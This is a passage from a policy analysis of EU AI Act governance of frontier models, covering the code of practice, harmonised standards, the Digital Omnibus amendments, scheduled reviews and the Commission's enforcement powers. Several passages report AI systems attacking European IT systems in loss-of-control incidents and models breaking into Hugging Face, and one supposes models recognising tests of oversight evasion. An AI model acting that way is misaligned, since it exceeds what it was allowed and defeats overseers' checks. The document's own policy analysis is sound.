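A company that follows the detailed version of this structure, as appropriate to its risks, is presumed to satisfy the measure. A company whose head of research also runs its risk assessments doesn't get that presumption, but it can still argue that the arrangement suits its organisation. Anyone interpreting the measure has to decide how convincing that argument must be.

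The report applies the usual methods of EU legal interpretation, based on the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related laws, and the purpose of the measure. It also applies proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should be read in a way that gives it practical effect. It describes how the measures reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries. From this analysis, it draws up priorities for all three measures and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

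As a study, the report does not amend the code or have the status of formal guidelines, although the EU's publications catalogue lists the Commission's digital department, which includes the AI Office, as its author. A company could ignore the checklist without breaking any rule. It would be unwise to do so without an explanation, because an official reviewing the company's framework can now compare it with the published list.

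Advocates could also use the report as a template. A lawyer and an experienced evaluator could write a similar study of the exceptions to external evaluation in a few months. It would set out the text, context and purpose of the exceptions, compare practice in fields such as aviation or medicine, and end with a one-page checklist. The AI Office could use the checklist in its next review of a model report, adapt it for guidance, or take wording from it for the 2027 revision. The office might ignore it, but evaluators could still use the study when negotiating access with companies.

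### Whether soft rules are worth the effort

Sceptics have good reasons to doubt the value of this work. Companies choose whether to sign, set their own risk tiers and write the reports that describe their own conduct. The text also lost some of its force before it was final. Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that members of Parliament complained that late changes had removed public transparency and weakened risk assessment. Signatories now have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. A future Commission under pressure from industry could also easily withdraw helpful guidance that this one issued.

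The duties in Article 55 are binding, and the AI Office cannot enforce them without deciding what they require. It will usually start from the code, which it has already endorsed. A signatory's framework also gives it something specific to check. Showing that a company's cybersecurity was not "adequate" could take years of argument between experts, whereas showing that the company promised a safeguard at a certain risk tier, reached that tier and released the model without the safeguard mainly requires documents. Non-binding rules therefore make a weak law easier to enforce, but *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) says the code's success depends on the political will and capacity to enforce the law.

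Interpretations are easier to reverse than legislation, but legislation is less secure than it looks. The Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's main high-risk rules by more than a year, shortly before they were due to apply. Interpretations can also become harder to reverse as companies build their procedures around them and the AI Office applies them in several cases. Some may spread beyond Europe. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that only four of the twenty jurisdictions had any binding legal requirement to assess systemic risks, so regulators elsewhere have few other detailed models to copy.

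A more serious weakness is that the public sees at most summaries of the reports, so advocates may win a strict reading of the code and never find out whether the AI Office applies it. They can partly protect against this by asking for rules that produce public evidence of compliance, such as a published call for evaluators or a statement naming those who tested a model. They can also try to get the same wording into a harmonised standard, which the AI Office could not quietly abandon.

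## Harmonised standards

A harmonised standard for frontier models would replace the code of practice as the usual way to show compliance and would have more legal force. Under Article 40 (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*), a general-purpose model that follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to conform with the duties in Chapter V "to the extent that" the standard covers them.

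According to the European Commission, following a cited standard shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. If a company tested a model exactly as the standard required, the AI Office would have to show that the testing still fell short of Article 55. The strength of a standard would therefore matter more to safety advocates than the strength of a code.

Standards also tend to last. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022), in *Standard Setting*, note that experts in mature fields have developed and updated some standards over decades. Other countries may copy them. Observers from Japan and Canada attended the drafting committee's plenary in November 2025, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

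Few of the participants specialise in frontier risk. The newsletter names organisations for consumers, trade unions, small firms, equality bodies and children's rights. SaferAI, a French non-profit, is the only group it names that works mainly on risks from advanced AI. The newsletter may not have named every specialist who attended, but one more would probably still be noticed.

This work can't fully begin yet, because the Commission has not asked anyone to write a standard for frontier models.

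### From request to citation

Pouget and colleagues break the process into six steps:

1. The Commission drafts a standardisation request, which states what the standards must cover and by when. It has to consult the AI Board and stakeholders, including the Advisory Forum, and needs the approval of government representatives.
2. Experts write the drafts. For the AI Act, they do so in Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up in June 2021. Its working groups need unanimity or, failing that, consensus.
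3. National standards bodies collect comments and vote on each complete draft in a public enquiry. The working group can accept a comment, find a compromise or reject it.
4. The national bodies hold a formal vote on the revised text. Comments at this stage should propose only minor edits.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
6. The Commission assesses it against the request and the Act. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal by implementing act.

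The best example so far is EN 18286, on quality management for companies that provide AI systems. Its public enquiry closed on 22 January 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates its citation to 14 October. The stages after the enquiry took less than nine months, but the whole process took almost 41 months from the Commission's first request in May 2023. At that pace, a request for frontier models in January 2027 would lead to the first cited standard around June 2030.

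Working groups sometimes settle a dispute by leaving the controversial material out of the standard. For safety advocates, an omission can be better than a weak clause. Under a standard that requires outside testing "where practicable", a company that finds it impracticable could still claim the presumption of conformity. If the standard doesn't mention outside testing, the company has no presumption on that point and must satisfy the AI Office in some other way.

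Every harmonised standard needs an annex, called Annex Z, that matches the standard's clauses to the legal duties they cover. Advocates who lose an argument about the standard's text can still argue that Annex Z should not list the disputed duty as covered.

### No request for frontier models

The Commission first requested standards in 2023 and replaced that request in 2025. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration by EU institutions, the Commission described both requests as covering the requirements for high-risk AI systems. The ten subjects include risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. Some of the standards may be useful to frontier developers, but none gives a presumption of conformity with the duties in Article 55.

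As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of a standardisation request for general-purpose models. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission is delaying the request so it can test the code of practice first. Article 40 requires the Commission to issue standardisation requests "without undue delay", but it qualifies those for general-purpose models with "as applicable". A complaint that the Commission has waited too long would therefore be hard to win.

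As a fallback, Article 41 lets the Commission write its own common specifications by implementing act, and a general-purpose model that follows them gets the same presumption of conformity, as the text on Springlex shows. A company may use other methods if it can justify them as at least equivalent. When the Commission cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal the specifications.

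However, the Commission can adopt common specifications under Article 41 only if the standards bodies have refused a request, missed its deadline or delivered something inadequate, and if the Commission expects no suitable standard to be cited within a reasonable period. It has made no request for frontier models, so it can't use common specifications yet. To replace the code now, it would have to use Article 56.

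The Commission has also been reluctant to use Article 41 where a standardisation request exists. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it said it had no plans at that stage for common specifications on high-risk systems, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved deficient.

### Why the high-risk standards ran late

The first request set a deadline of 30 April 2025. JTC 21 missed it, and CEN-CENELEC published EN 18286 about 15 months later. The delay helped persuade legislators to postpone the high-risk rules.

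Commission officials told the November 2025 plenary that a shortage of technical expertise was largely to blame. The drafts also needed extensive rework. A dozen officials reviewed them all in February 2025 and found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. By December, the group writing the risk management standard was working through more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions, and another group was comprehensively rewriting the cybersecurity draft after criticism from the Commission. The workload was heavy enough that JTC 21 issued a paper with tips on managing stress, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

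In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced a small group, drawn from "already-active experts", to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reports that the fast track kept the public enquiry as a final step, and that critics thought the smaller group and shortened steps weakened the principle of consensus.

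If work on frontier models also falls behind, the organisers may again give the final drafting to people who are already taking part. Anyone who waits for a request before joining could therefore miss it.

### What comes from ISO and IEC

European drafters usually try to build on the work of the international bodies ISO and IEC, partly because world trade rules discourage countries from using standards to block imports. Agreements between the organisations allow Europe to adopt an international standard in full. For instance, SC 42, the international committee on AI, leads work on a logging standard that JTC 21 is following.

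The Commission has already judged ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, unsuitable for the Act's quality management rules because its concept of risk is fundamentally different. ISO's management standards treat risk as an effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad for the organisation, while the Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. JTC 21 therefore had to write a separate standard, EN 18286.

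SC 42 does not yet seem to offer much for a frontier safety standard. In December 2025, ETUC listed SC 42 projects with new or completed ballots, including vocabulary for generative AI, guidance on human oversight and a draft on AI-enhanced nudging. The nudging draft is relevant to harmful manipulation, but none of the project descriptions mentions tests for biological or cyber capabilities, or for loss of control. If SC 42 took up those subjects before Europe did, JTC 21 might start from a text that American and Chinese bodies had helped negotiate.

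### What participation takes

| Route | What it requires | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| National standards body | Joining its AI committee, usually for a fee | Influence on the country's comments and votes; possible appointment as a drafting expert |
| Recognised European organisation | Persuading it to adopt a position or send an expert | Participation without joining a national committee, but no national vote |
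| Public enquiry | Being a stakeholder in a CEN or CENELEC member country | Written comments on a complete draft |

EU law recognises four European organisations to represent stakeholders in standard-setting: ANEC for consumers, ECOS for the environment, ETUC for workers and Small Business Standards for small firms. Other non-profits take part, including 5Rights, Equinet and Algorithm Audit. SaferAI's representatives attended the 2025 plenary as members of national delegations. Joining a national delegation is probably the most realistic route for a small safety group.

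The enquiry is the cheapest route, but it comes late, and the national deadline may be earlier than the European one. Drafts can also cost money. Germany's standards body, DIN (2026), lists its edition of the EN 18286 draft from €149.80.

Expert time costs far more. CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts or, by default, reimburse their travel, and the November 2025 plenary alone lasted four days. An organisation that assigned someone half-time to a standard for 41 months would spend about 1.7 person-years on it, plus fees and travel. That person would also need the technical knowledge to draft requirements and the patience to defend the same wording at several meetings.

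Established groups spread this cost over many subjects. ETUC has the equivalent of 3.6 full-time staff overseeing all its standards work, from machinery to AI, and roughly 14 to 17 experts in technical committees, according to a presentation published by CEN-CENELEC (2026). The EU helps fund the groups' work across all subjects, with average yearly operating grants of €1.37 million for ANEC, €833,000 for ECOS and €366,000 for ETUC.

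Individual experts can apply for funding from StandICT.eu, a programme that has distributed over €7 million to more than 900 people. That averages less than €8,000 each, which would pay for some travel but not a salary. The Commission says the programme's next call will focus on AI and harmonised standards.

Joining also limits what a group can say in public. Experts may not reveal the contents of working drafts or details of ongoing discussions, so a campaign group that learned of a bad clause in a working group could oppose it there but not publish it. Experts must also follow a code of conduct that requires them to work for the benefit of Europe as a whole, even against the wishes of whoever pays them.

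### Who sits in JTC 21

About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the November 2025 plenary. Nobody has published a full breakdown of their employers. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but no other affiliation, and the Commission holds no official statistics.

The best available figure for the experts' backgrounds comes from a questionnaire that JTC 21's own inclusiveness group launched in March 2025. According to the Commission, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, says a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. It took its complaint to the Ombudsman.

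Both could be right. "Independents" could include consultants with corporate clients, and a headcount does not show who writes the drafts or who can afford to attend every meeting. The Commission defends a central role for industry because companies will use the standards and have much of the necessary expertise.

Groups with modest resources have still gained influential positions. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC has experts in every working group, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits it with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning. This shows that ANEC had access, but not that it had influence, since the credit does not identify any clause that ANEC changed.

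On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration in the complaint and accepted that the Commission reviews standards meaningfully before approving them (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The Ombudsman also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency, but this is a suggestion, so drafts and minutes may well stay closed.

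### Whether a standard would freeze weak practice

Critics fear that companies would write their existing practices into a standard, and that the presumption of conformity would then protect those practices for years. This risk is especially high in frontier safety because its methods are new. Suppose experts agreed in 2028 on tests for whether a model evades oversight, and the Commission cited a standard containing them in 2030. By then models might recognise the tests, but a company could still rely on them for the presumption of conformity.

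The code handles this better because it requires evaluations to keep up with the state of the art. A standard that copied that wording might have trouble passing the Commission's assessment. Under the Commission's checklist, tests should be reproducible and requirements should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. The checklist also discourages requirements about a company's competence or resources, which could count against rules on evaluators' qualifications or computing power. The Commission does not seem to apply that criterion rigidly, since it cited EN 18286, which covers how organisations manage themselves.

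Other checks would remain if safety experts stayed away, so supporters of participation overstate their case when they say a weak standard would then be guaranteed. Public authorities and academics also sit on the committee. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 and sent back the cybersecurity draft. Parliament or a member state can formally object to a cited standard, after which the Commission may restrict or withdraw the citation.

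But these checks would be weaker for frontier models than for high-risk systems. The Commission states that it can't interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard was properly developed and matches the law. Article 55 is worded so generally that even an undemanding standard might match it. The technical content would depend mostly on who drafted it, so the supporters are right that outside experts need to be present.

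Until the Commission issues a request, advocates have more to gain from influencing its content than from a full-time seat. They could argue for leaving fast-changing evaluation methods to the code and starting with stable subjects, such as incident-report formats or the security of model weights. They would first need a legal answer on whether a standard for one duty would stop providers from relying on the code for the others, which the Act does not explain. The Commission could settle this in the request or in its guidelines.

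A group that expects to take part eventually could have one person join a national committee now and follow the risk management and cybersecurity drafts. JTC 21 would probably reuse the definitions from those drafts in any standards for frontier models, and that person would already count as an active expert if the drafting group shrank again.

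## The scheduled review and further amendments

Standards, codes and guidelines can only explain duties that are already in the Act. Parliament and the Council have to amend the Act to add a duty or remove a limit in the text. The Act schedules its main reviews for August 2028 and August 2029, but legislators first amended it in July 2026, less than two years after it entered into force.

### What only legislation can fix

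Some of the gaps that worry safety advocates are in the wording itself:

- Article 55 contains no duty to obtain outside approval before releasing a model.
- Most duties depend on placing a model on the market, which leaves doubt about models that a company keeps in-house.
- The Commission has no deadline for designating a model.
- Advocacy groups have no explicit right to complain about a model's provider.
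- The AI Office is part of the Commission, and replacing it with an independent agency would take a new law.
- The Commission can fine a provider, but the Act gives victims no right to compensation.

The Commission can change the compute threshold by itself, but it can do little about these. For example, it could promise in guidelines to answer every designation request within three months, but a later Commission could drop the promise. An amendment would last longer, and it would bind providers that have not signed the code.

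### Why reopening the text is risky

Only the Commission can formally propose an amendment. Parliament can ask for one by a majority of its members, but the Commission can refuse if it gives reasons. Once there is a proposal, Parliament and the Council can rewrite it and add subjects that the Commission left out, so advocates who persuaded the Commission to propose a new safety duty could end up without that duty and with a weaker Article 55.

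Suppose that a stronger Article 55 would be worth 40 points a year on the scale used earlier, and a weaker one would cost 30. If reopening the text has a 10 per cent chance of strengthening the article and a 20 per cent chance of weakening it, the expected result is a loss:

0.10 × 40 − 0.20 × 30 = −2 points a year

After a serious incident, the two chances might be reversed:

0.20 × 40 − 0.10 × 30 = +5 points a year

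The figures are invented. The gaps in the law are equally bad in both cases, but the answer depends on who is likely to have a majority when negotiations begin.

### The Digital Omnibus as a test

The Digital Omnibus is the only real evidence of what happens when legislators reopen the Act. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, mainly to postpone the high-risk rules, because the standards companies needed were late.

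The Commission prepared the proposal quickly, publishing it five weeks after the close of a four-week call for evidence that drew 513 responses. It published no impact assessment with the proposal, on the grounds that the changes were "technical in nature". It estimated that the changes would save €297 million to €433 million, but did not estimate any loss of protection because it maintained that the substantive requirements would stay the same.

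Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right European People's Party, and Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, led the work in Parliament. Parliament adopted its first amendments on 26 March 2026, and its negotiators reached a deal with the Council on 7 May. Two groups further to the right, Patriots for Europe and the European Conservatives and Reformists, then tabled 14 more amendments between them. On 16 June the plenary adopted only the negotiated text, according to the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament’s first reading* (2026).

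The Council approved the law on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before many of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The process took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force, compared with more than three years for the original Act.

| Subject | Proposal of November 2025 | Law in force since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the high-risk rules | After the Commission confirms that standards or other support are available, with a final deadline | Fixed dates: 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
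| Staff training in AI | The Commission and governments encourage it; companies lose their general duty | Companies keep a weaker duty |
| Registration of systems that providers consider exempt from the high-risk rules | Abolished | Kept, with fewer details |
| AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No change | Banned from 2 December 2026 |
| AI in machinery | No change | Moves to separate machinery rules, which the Commission must update |
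| AI Office's powers over AI systems | The Commission defines them later by implementing act | Set out in the Act, including inspections |
| Time for older generative systems to start marking their output | Six months | Four months |

The result satisfied few people. In *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, Stan (2026) reported that industry found the EU's wider deregulation drive too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026), who considers the Act overregulation, called the changes "more cosmetic than real". Critics who share that view have good reason to ask for further amendments.

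### What changed for models and for the AI Office

The Omnibus did not change the Commission's powers to investigate model providers. Apart from the new procedure for assessing codes of practice, the main change for models is that providers may now process sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct certain harmful biases.

The AI Office gained much more power over AI systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the Office's wider enforcement role among eight changes that companies should prioritise. The Office is now the only supervisor of most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, developed the underlying model. An example is a chatbot that runs on the company's own model. The Office also supervises AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still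 supervise systems in some areas, including law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

For these systems, the Future of Life Institute's copy of the law shows that the AI Office can:

- enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff;
- order a company to give access to a system and explain it;
- make a company's promises legally binding;
- impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover.

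Safety advocates could use this in two ways. First, the AI Office can act on complaints under Article 85, which any person or organisation can file. A group with no right to complain about a model could complain about the chatbot built on it, if it can point to a breach of the rules for systems. Second, the Office may use what it learns in these inspections "only for the purpose of this Regulation". Because the regulation includes Chapter V, this seems to let the Office use evidence from a chatbot inspection in a case about the model, though no court has ruled on this.

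The Omnibus also requires the EU to give the AI Office "adequate resources", but it doesn't specify how much and makes them subject to the normal budget process. The Commission had estimated that the new tasks in its proposal would need 53 full-time posts, and that it could fill 15 of them by moving existing staff.

### How far a reopened text can move

The Omnibus mostly reduced or delayed the Act's requirements, which supports the case against reopening the text. Negotiators also added two changes to the final law that the Commission had not proposed, moving machinery out of the main high-risk rules and narrowing the definition of a safety component.

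However, the Omnibus left the frontier duties unchanged. One likely reason is that the main argument for delay, that companies lacked standards for high-risk systems, did not apply to them. Model providers already had a code of practice and had been subject to their duties since August 2025. If this explanation is right, keeping the code up to date also helps protect Article 55, because an outdated code would give lawmakers an excuse to suspend the duties in the next Omnibus.

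This protection may be weaker next time. In 2025 the Commission could not yet fine providers under Chapter V, so they had less to gain from weakening the chapter. They will also have more specific complaints after several years of enforcement.

The ban on sexual images shows that legislators can add a strict rule to a deregulation package. The harm was easy to understand and the ban was narrow. It also applies to systems not intended to produce such images, if the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures.

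Advocates could borrow that structure and propose banning the sale of systems that reproducibly help users make biological weapons, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. The ban would still apply only when a company markets a system or puts it into service, and it would need a clear test for "reproducible". Campaigning for it would also be harder, because the harm has not yet happened.

### What the Commission must review, and when

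The Omnibus did not change Article 112, so the original review dates still apply. The European Commission's *Article 112* sets out a series of reports to Parliament and the Council.

| Due | What the Commission must assess | Use for frontier safety |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | The lists of banned practices and high-risk uses | A possible route to a new ban |
| 2 August 2028 | Whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources, and whether to upgrade it | The most direct opening |
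| 2 August 2028, then every four years | Supervision and governance, the high-risk categories and the transparency rules | An opening on supervision |
| 2 August 2028, then every four years | Progress on standards for energy-efficient general-purpose models, and whether binding measures are needed | Little |
| 2 August 2029, then every four years | The whole Act, including whether the EU needs a separate agency | The main opening for new duties |
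| 2 August 2031 | Enforcement in the first years, and again the need for an agency | A second chance for an agency |

A separate review in 2028 covers voluntary codes of conduct for AI systems that are not high-risk. These codes are different from the similarly named code of practice for models.

The Commission must submit a proposal for amendments with its August 2029 and August 2031 reports "where appropriate", so it can decide that none is needed. Paragraph 10 also requires it to propose amendments whenever necessary, taking into account developments in technology and the effects of AI on health, safety and fundamental rights. Because the Commission judges what is necessary, in practice it can propose amendments at any time.

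Frontier safety could easily be left out of these reports. Article 112 requires the Commission to examine the fines that member states impose, but it does not mention the Commission's own fines on model providers. It also requires the AI Office to develop a participative method for assessing risk, but only for the lists of high-risk uses, banned practices and systems with transparency duties. The article does not require the Commission to assess whether the four duties in Article 55 work. The 2029 review of the whole Act should cover them, but advocates may have to insist on it.

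The 2029 date is also awkward because the next European elections are due that June and a new Commission normally takes office several months later. A report published on 2 August would come from an outgoing Commission, which would probably leave any major proposal to its successor. If the new Commission made a proposal in March 2030, it would become law around November 2030 at the speed of the Omnibus, or around June 2033 at the speed of the original Act. The review matters much less to an advocate who expects the dangerous period to come before then.

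### The renewal of delegated powers

The Commission's power to adopt delegated acts on the compute threshold and the designation criteria is in a five-year term that ends around 1 August 2029. Parliament or the Council can oppose a renewal until about 1 May, and the Commission's report on the power is due six months before that deadline. Parliament's last session before an election is usually in April, so its members would have to vote by then.

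The Commission's power will probably renew automatically, since renewal needs no vote. If either institution objected, the threshold would stay at its current level until legislators amended the Act. The Commission would lose the power to lower the threshold or add capability tests, so opposing renewal would be a poor choice for anyone who expects training methods to keep changing. It might still appeal to an advocate who fears a higher threshold.

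### Openings in late 2026

More simplification is likely. The Commission linked the Omnibus to a wider Digital Fitness Check of its digital laws, which could lead to further proposals. According to *EU-kommissionen fortsätter förenklingsarbetet på det digitala området*, by Sweden's main business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, simplification and competitiveness remain high on the agenda in the Commission's 2027 work programme. Duball (2026), in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*, reported that Michael McGrath, the commissioner for justice and consumer protection, said in November that simplification "does not mean deregulation". The Commission also said the AI Omnibus would simplify the rules without lowering protection, so his assurance does not rule out another delay.

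The most active push for stronger rules concerns liability, or who pays when AI causes harm. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. In a debate on 22 October 2026, Socialist and Green members of Parliament called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants them to cover the testing and development of AI as well, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). According to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), recent incidents with AI agents have made that question more pressing.

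Liability rules would fill a gap that fines leave. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the original Act, argues that a fine can punish a company without compensating anyone, and that victims still struggle to prove who was at fault and what caused the harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, covers software and will help some victims. But only individuals can claim under it, so a company could not claim if an AI agent broke into its systems.

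For safety advocates, a liability law has a tactical advantage over amending the Act, because it would be separate legislation and they could ask for it without formally reopening Article 55. It would also give companies a financial reason to prevent harm that no regulator had thought to test for. It would work less well for the worst catastrophes, because no company could pay for the damage.

The politics are difficult. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reported that Jozef Síkela, the Commission's representative in the debate, said governments in the Council had been very reluctant to take up the withdrawn directive. Kokalari opposed more regulation and pointed to the rules the EU already has. Her party is the largest in Parliament, so new rules would be hard to pass without the support of at least some of its members.

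That party is not completely united. Axel Voss, a German member, proposed an international inspection regime with mandatory pre-market testing of AI systems, incident notification and liability. His proposal was for a global agreement rather than an EU law, but advocates seeking centre-right support could start with him. They would probably do better with a narrow liability proposal, for example on autonomous cyberattacks, than by trying to revive the whole directive. Stanciuc reports that even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out such attacks.

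Parliament has also shown some support for tighter oversight. On 12 November it passed a resolution on AI in democracy and public administration by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). The resolution is not binding, and a vote on how public bodies should use AI is weak evidence of how the same members would vote on costly duties for AI companies.

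### Evidence to collect before the review

The Commission will probably start gathering material for the August 2028 reports in 2027. Article 112 requires it to take account of findings from "other relevant bodies or sources", which can include outside research. National governments must also supply information when the Commission asks. Future of Life Institute's *The AI Act* lists eight evaluation tasks in which member states have a role, running from 2025 until at least 2031. Advocates could therefore send the same evidence to national ministries.

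The most useful evidence would separate gaps in the law from failures to enforce it. If advocates show only that a model caused harm, the Commission can answer that it already had the power to act. Advocates could keep a public register of which duty, if any, applied to each incident, what the AI Office did and how long it took. Suppose that by 2028 the register contained 30 incidents, of which 18 involved a duty and the AI Office acted, eight involved a duty and it did nothing, and four involved no duty. Only the four incidents where no duty applied would support a new one, while the eight where the AI Office did nothing would be evidence for the report on its powers and resources.

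Researchers have until 2 August 2027, when the grace period for older models ends, to record how providers test, secure and document those models. Without that record, nobody will be able to show whether the Act changed these practices. For new models, researchers could log how many days outside evaluators had with each model before its release and whether the company published the results.

Advocates also need cost figures, because companies will probably bring savings estimates like the Commission's to the next review. An evaluation group could publish what it charges for a full set of tests and compare it with the cost of training the model. If the tests cost €2 million and the training cost €500 million, testing would add 0.4 per cent to the training cost.

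Staffing is easier to check. A member of Parliament could ask each year how many of the 53 estimated posts the Commission has filled, and how many of the new staff work on systems rather than models. If work on chatbots and online platforms is drawing experts away from frontier models, the answers should show it before the 2028 report.

Finally, advocates should have two short texts ready before any new proposal appears: the amendment they most want, and a defence of Article 55 with evidence for each of its four duties. The Omnibus proposal came only nine weeks after its call for evidence opened, which is too little time to do the research from scratch.

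## Whether the Commission will use its enforcement powers

New legislation and harmonised standards are years away, so advocates who want results sooner have to rely on the duties already in the Act. Getting a model designated, prompting an alert or winning a strict reading of the code helps only if providers expect the Commission to act against them when they ignore the result.

By early December 2026, four months after its enforcement powers took effect, the Commission had sent model providers several rounds of questions and was reportedly preparing its first formal investigations. It had not announced any model evaluations, required safety measures or fines.

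### The case for full enforcement, and the replies to it

In November 2026, three non-profits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter to the European Council, where the EU's heads of state and government meet. Two members of Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk, they argue that systemic risk changed drastically in 2026 because the newest models, led by Anthropic's Mythos, gained dangerous cyberattack capabilities, and because AI systems attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents.

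The signatories want the Commission to follow its questions with its full range of enforcement powers, escalating from evaluations to market removal and fines. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, for example on compute use and test results. They believe European companies would benefit too.

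Their two main requests depend on each other. Suppose one company tests its model thoroughly and reports that it completes 60 per cent of a set of cyberattacks, while a rival with an equally capable model tests carelessly and reports 30 per cent. A regulator that can impose penalties but can't check the figures would pursue the company that tested thoroughly.

The European Council cannot order the Commission to fine anyone. But its members influence the EU budget, and the Commission would find it easier to confront a large American company if it knew it had their support.

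Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, says the existing rules are sufficient. In a Reuters interview on 9 October, carried by Dunya News as *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*, she said the Act covers the entire lifecycle of AI models. She rejected the criticism that it is already outdated, saying legislators had anticipated new developments by requiring risk assessments, outside expertise and continued monitoring. In Dublin five days later, she said the Commission would "stand ready to take all necessary steps", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

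Some members of Parliament doubt that the Commission will act quickly enough. Axel Voss, who belongs to the same German party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-changing field (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). According to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and he called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

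Virkkunen and the doubters could both be right, she about the law and they about how the Commission applies it. Whether the Act covers testing inside a company is a separate legal dispute. The rest of the disagreement is about the AI Office's capacity and the Commission's willingness to face a political fight.

### The escalation ladder

The Commission's powers over model providers are in four articles of the Act.

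| Article | What the Commission can do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and answers | It needs the information to assess compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an interface or to the source code | The answers under Article 91 were insufficient, or the Commission is investigating systemic risks; it must consult the AI Board first |
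| 93 | Require the provider to comply or reduce a risk; restrict, withdraw or recall the model; make the provider's own commitments binding | The step is necessary and appropriate; requiring risk reduction also takes an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" |
| 101 | Fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider acted intentionally or negligently, and had a chance to answer the Commission's preliminary findings |

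Article 94 protects providers. The Commission must give reasons for a measure, explain how to appeal and normally hear the provider first.

The Commission can skip some of these steps. It could fine a company for breaching Article 55 without evaluating its model. The part of Article 93 that lets it order compliance with Articles 53 and 54, on documentation and on representatives for non-EU companies, doesn't mention Article 55. But before the Commission can order a company to add safeguards against a systemic risk, it has to evaluate the model and find serious grounds for concern. An AI Office that never evaluates models would therefore give up this power, which is one of its most useful.

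The AI Office can start a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it demands access or orders a measure. If the provider then offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. This could produce results much faster than a fine. The commitment would be easy to check if it were specific, such as giving three independent teams 20 business days with each new model. A promise to "strengthen internal processes" would mostly let both sides drop the matter without much changing.

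The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, for which it is more than 3 per cent of turnover. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) confirms the 3 per cent maximum for model providers. Some press reports, including the one in Dunya News, give 7 per cent, which is the maximum for practices the Act bans.

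Even the maximum may not deter a company in a close race. Suppose that thorough testing would delay a release by six weeks and cost the company with €20 billion in turnover €200 million in lost sales. If it saw a 10 per cent chance of the maximum fine, skipping the tests would cost it an expected €60 million, so it would skip them. The power to take a model off the EU market, which RANE (2026) lists among the AI Office's new powers, could change that calculation. If the EU brought in a fifth of the company's turnover, a 5 per cent chance of losing a year of EU sales would cost it an expected €200 million more. (All these figures are invented.)

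Withdrawal is also the hardest power to use, because European businesses would lose a product they rely on. A temporary restriction on one risky feature is a more believable threat.

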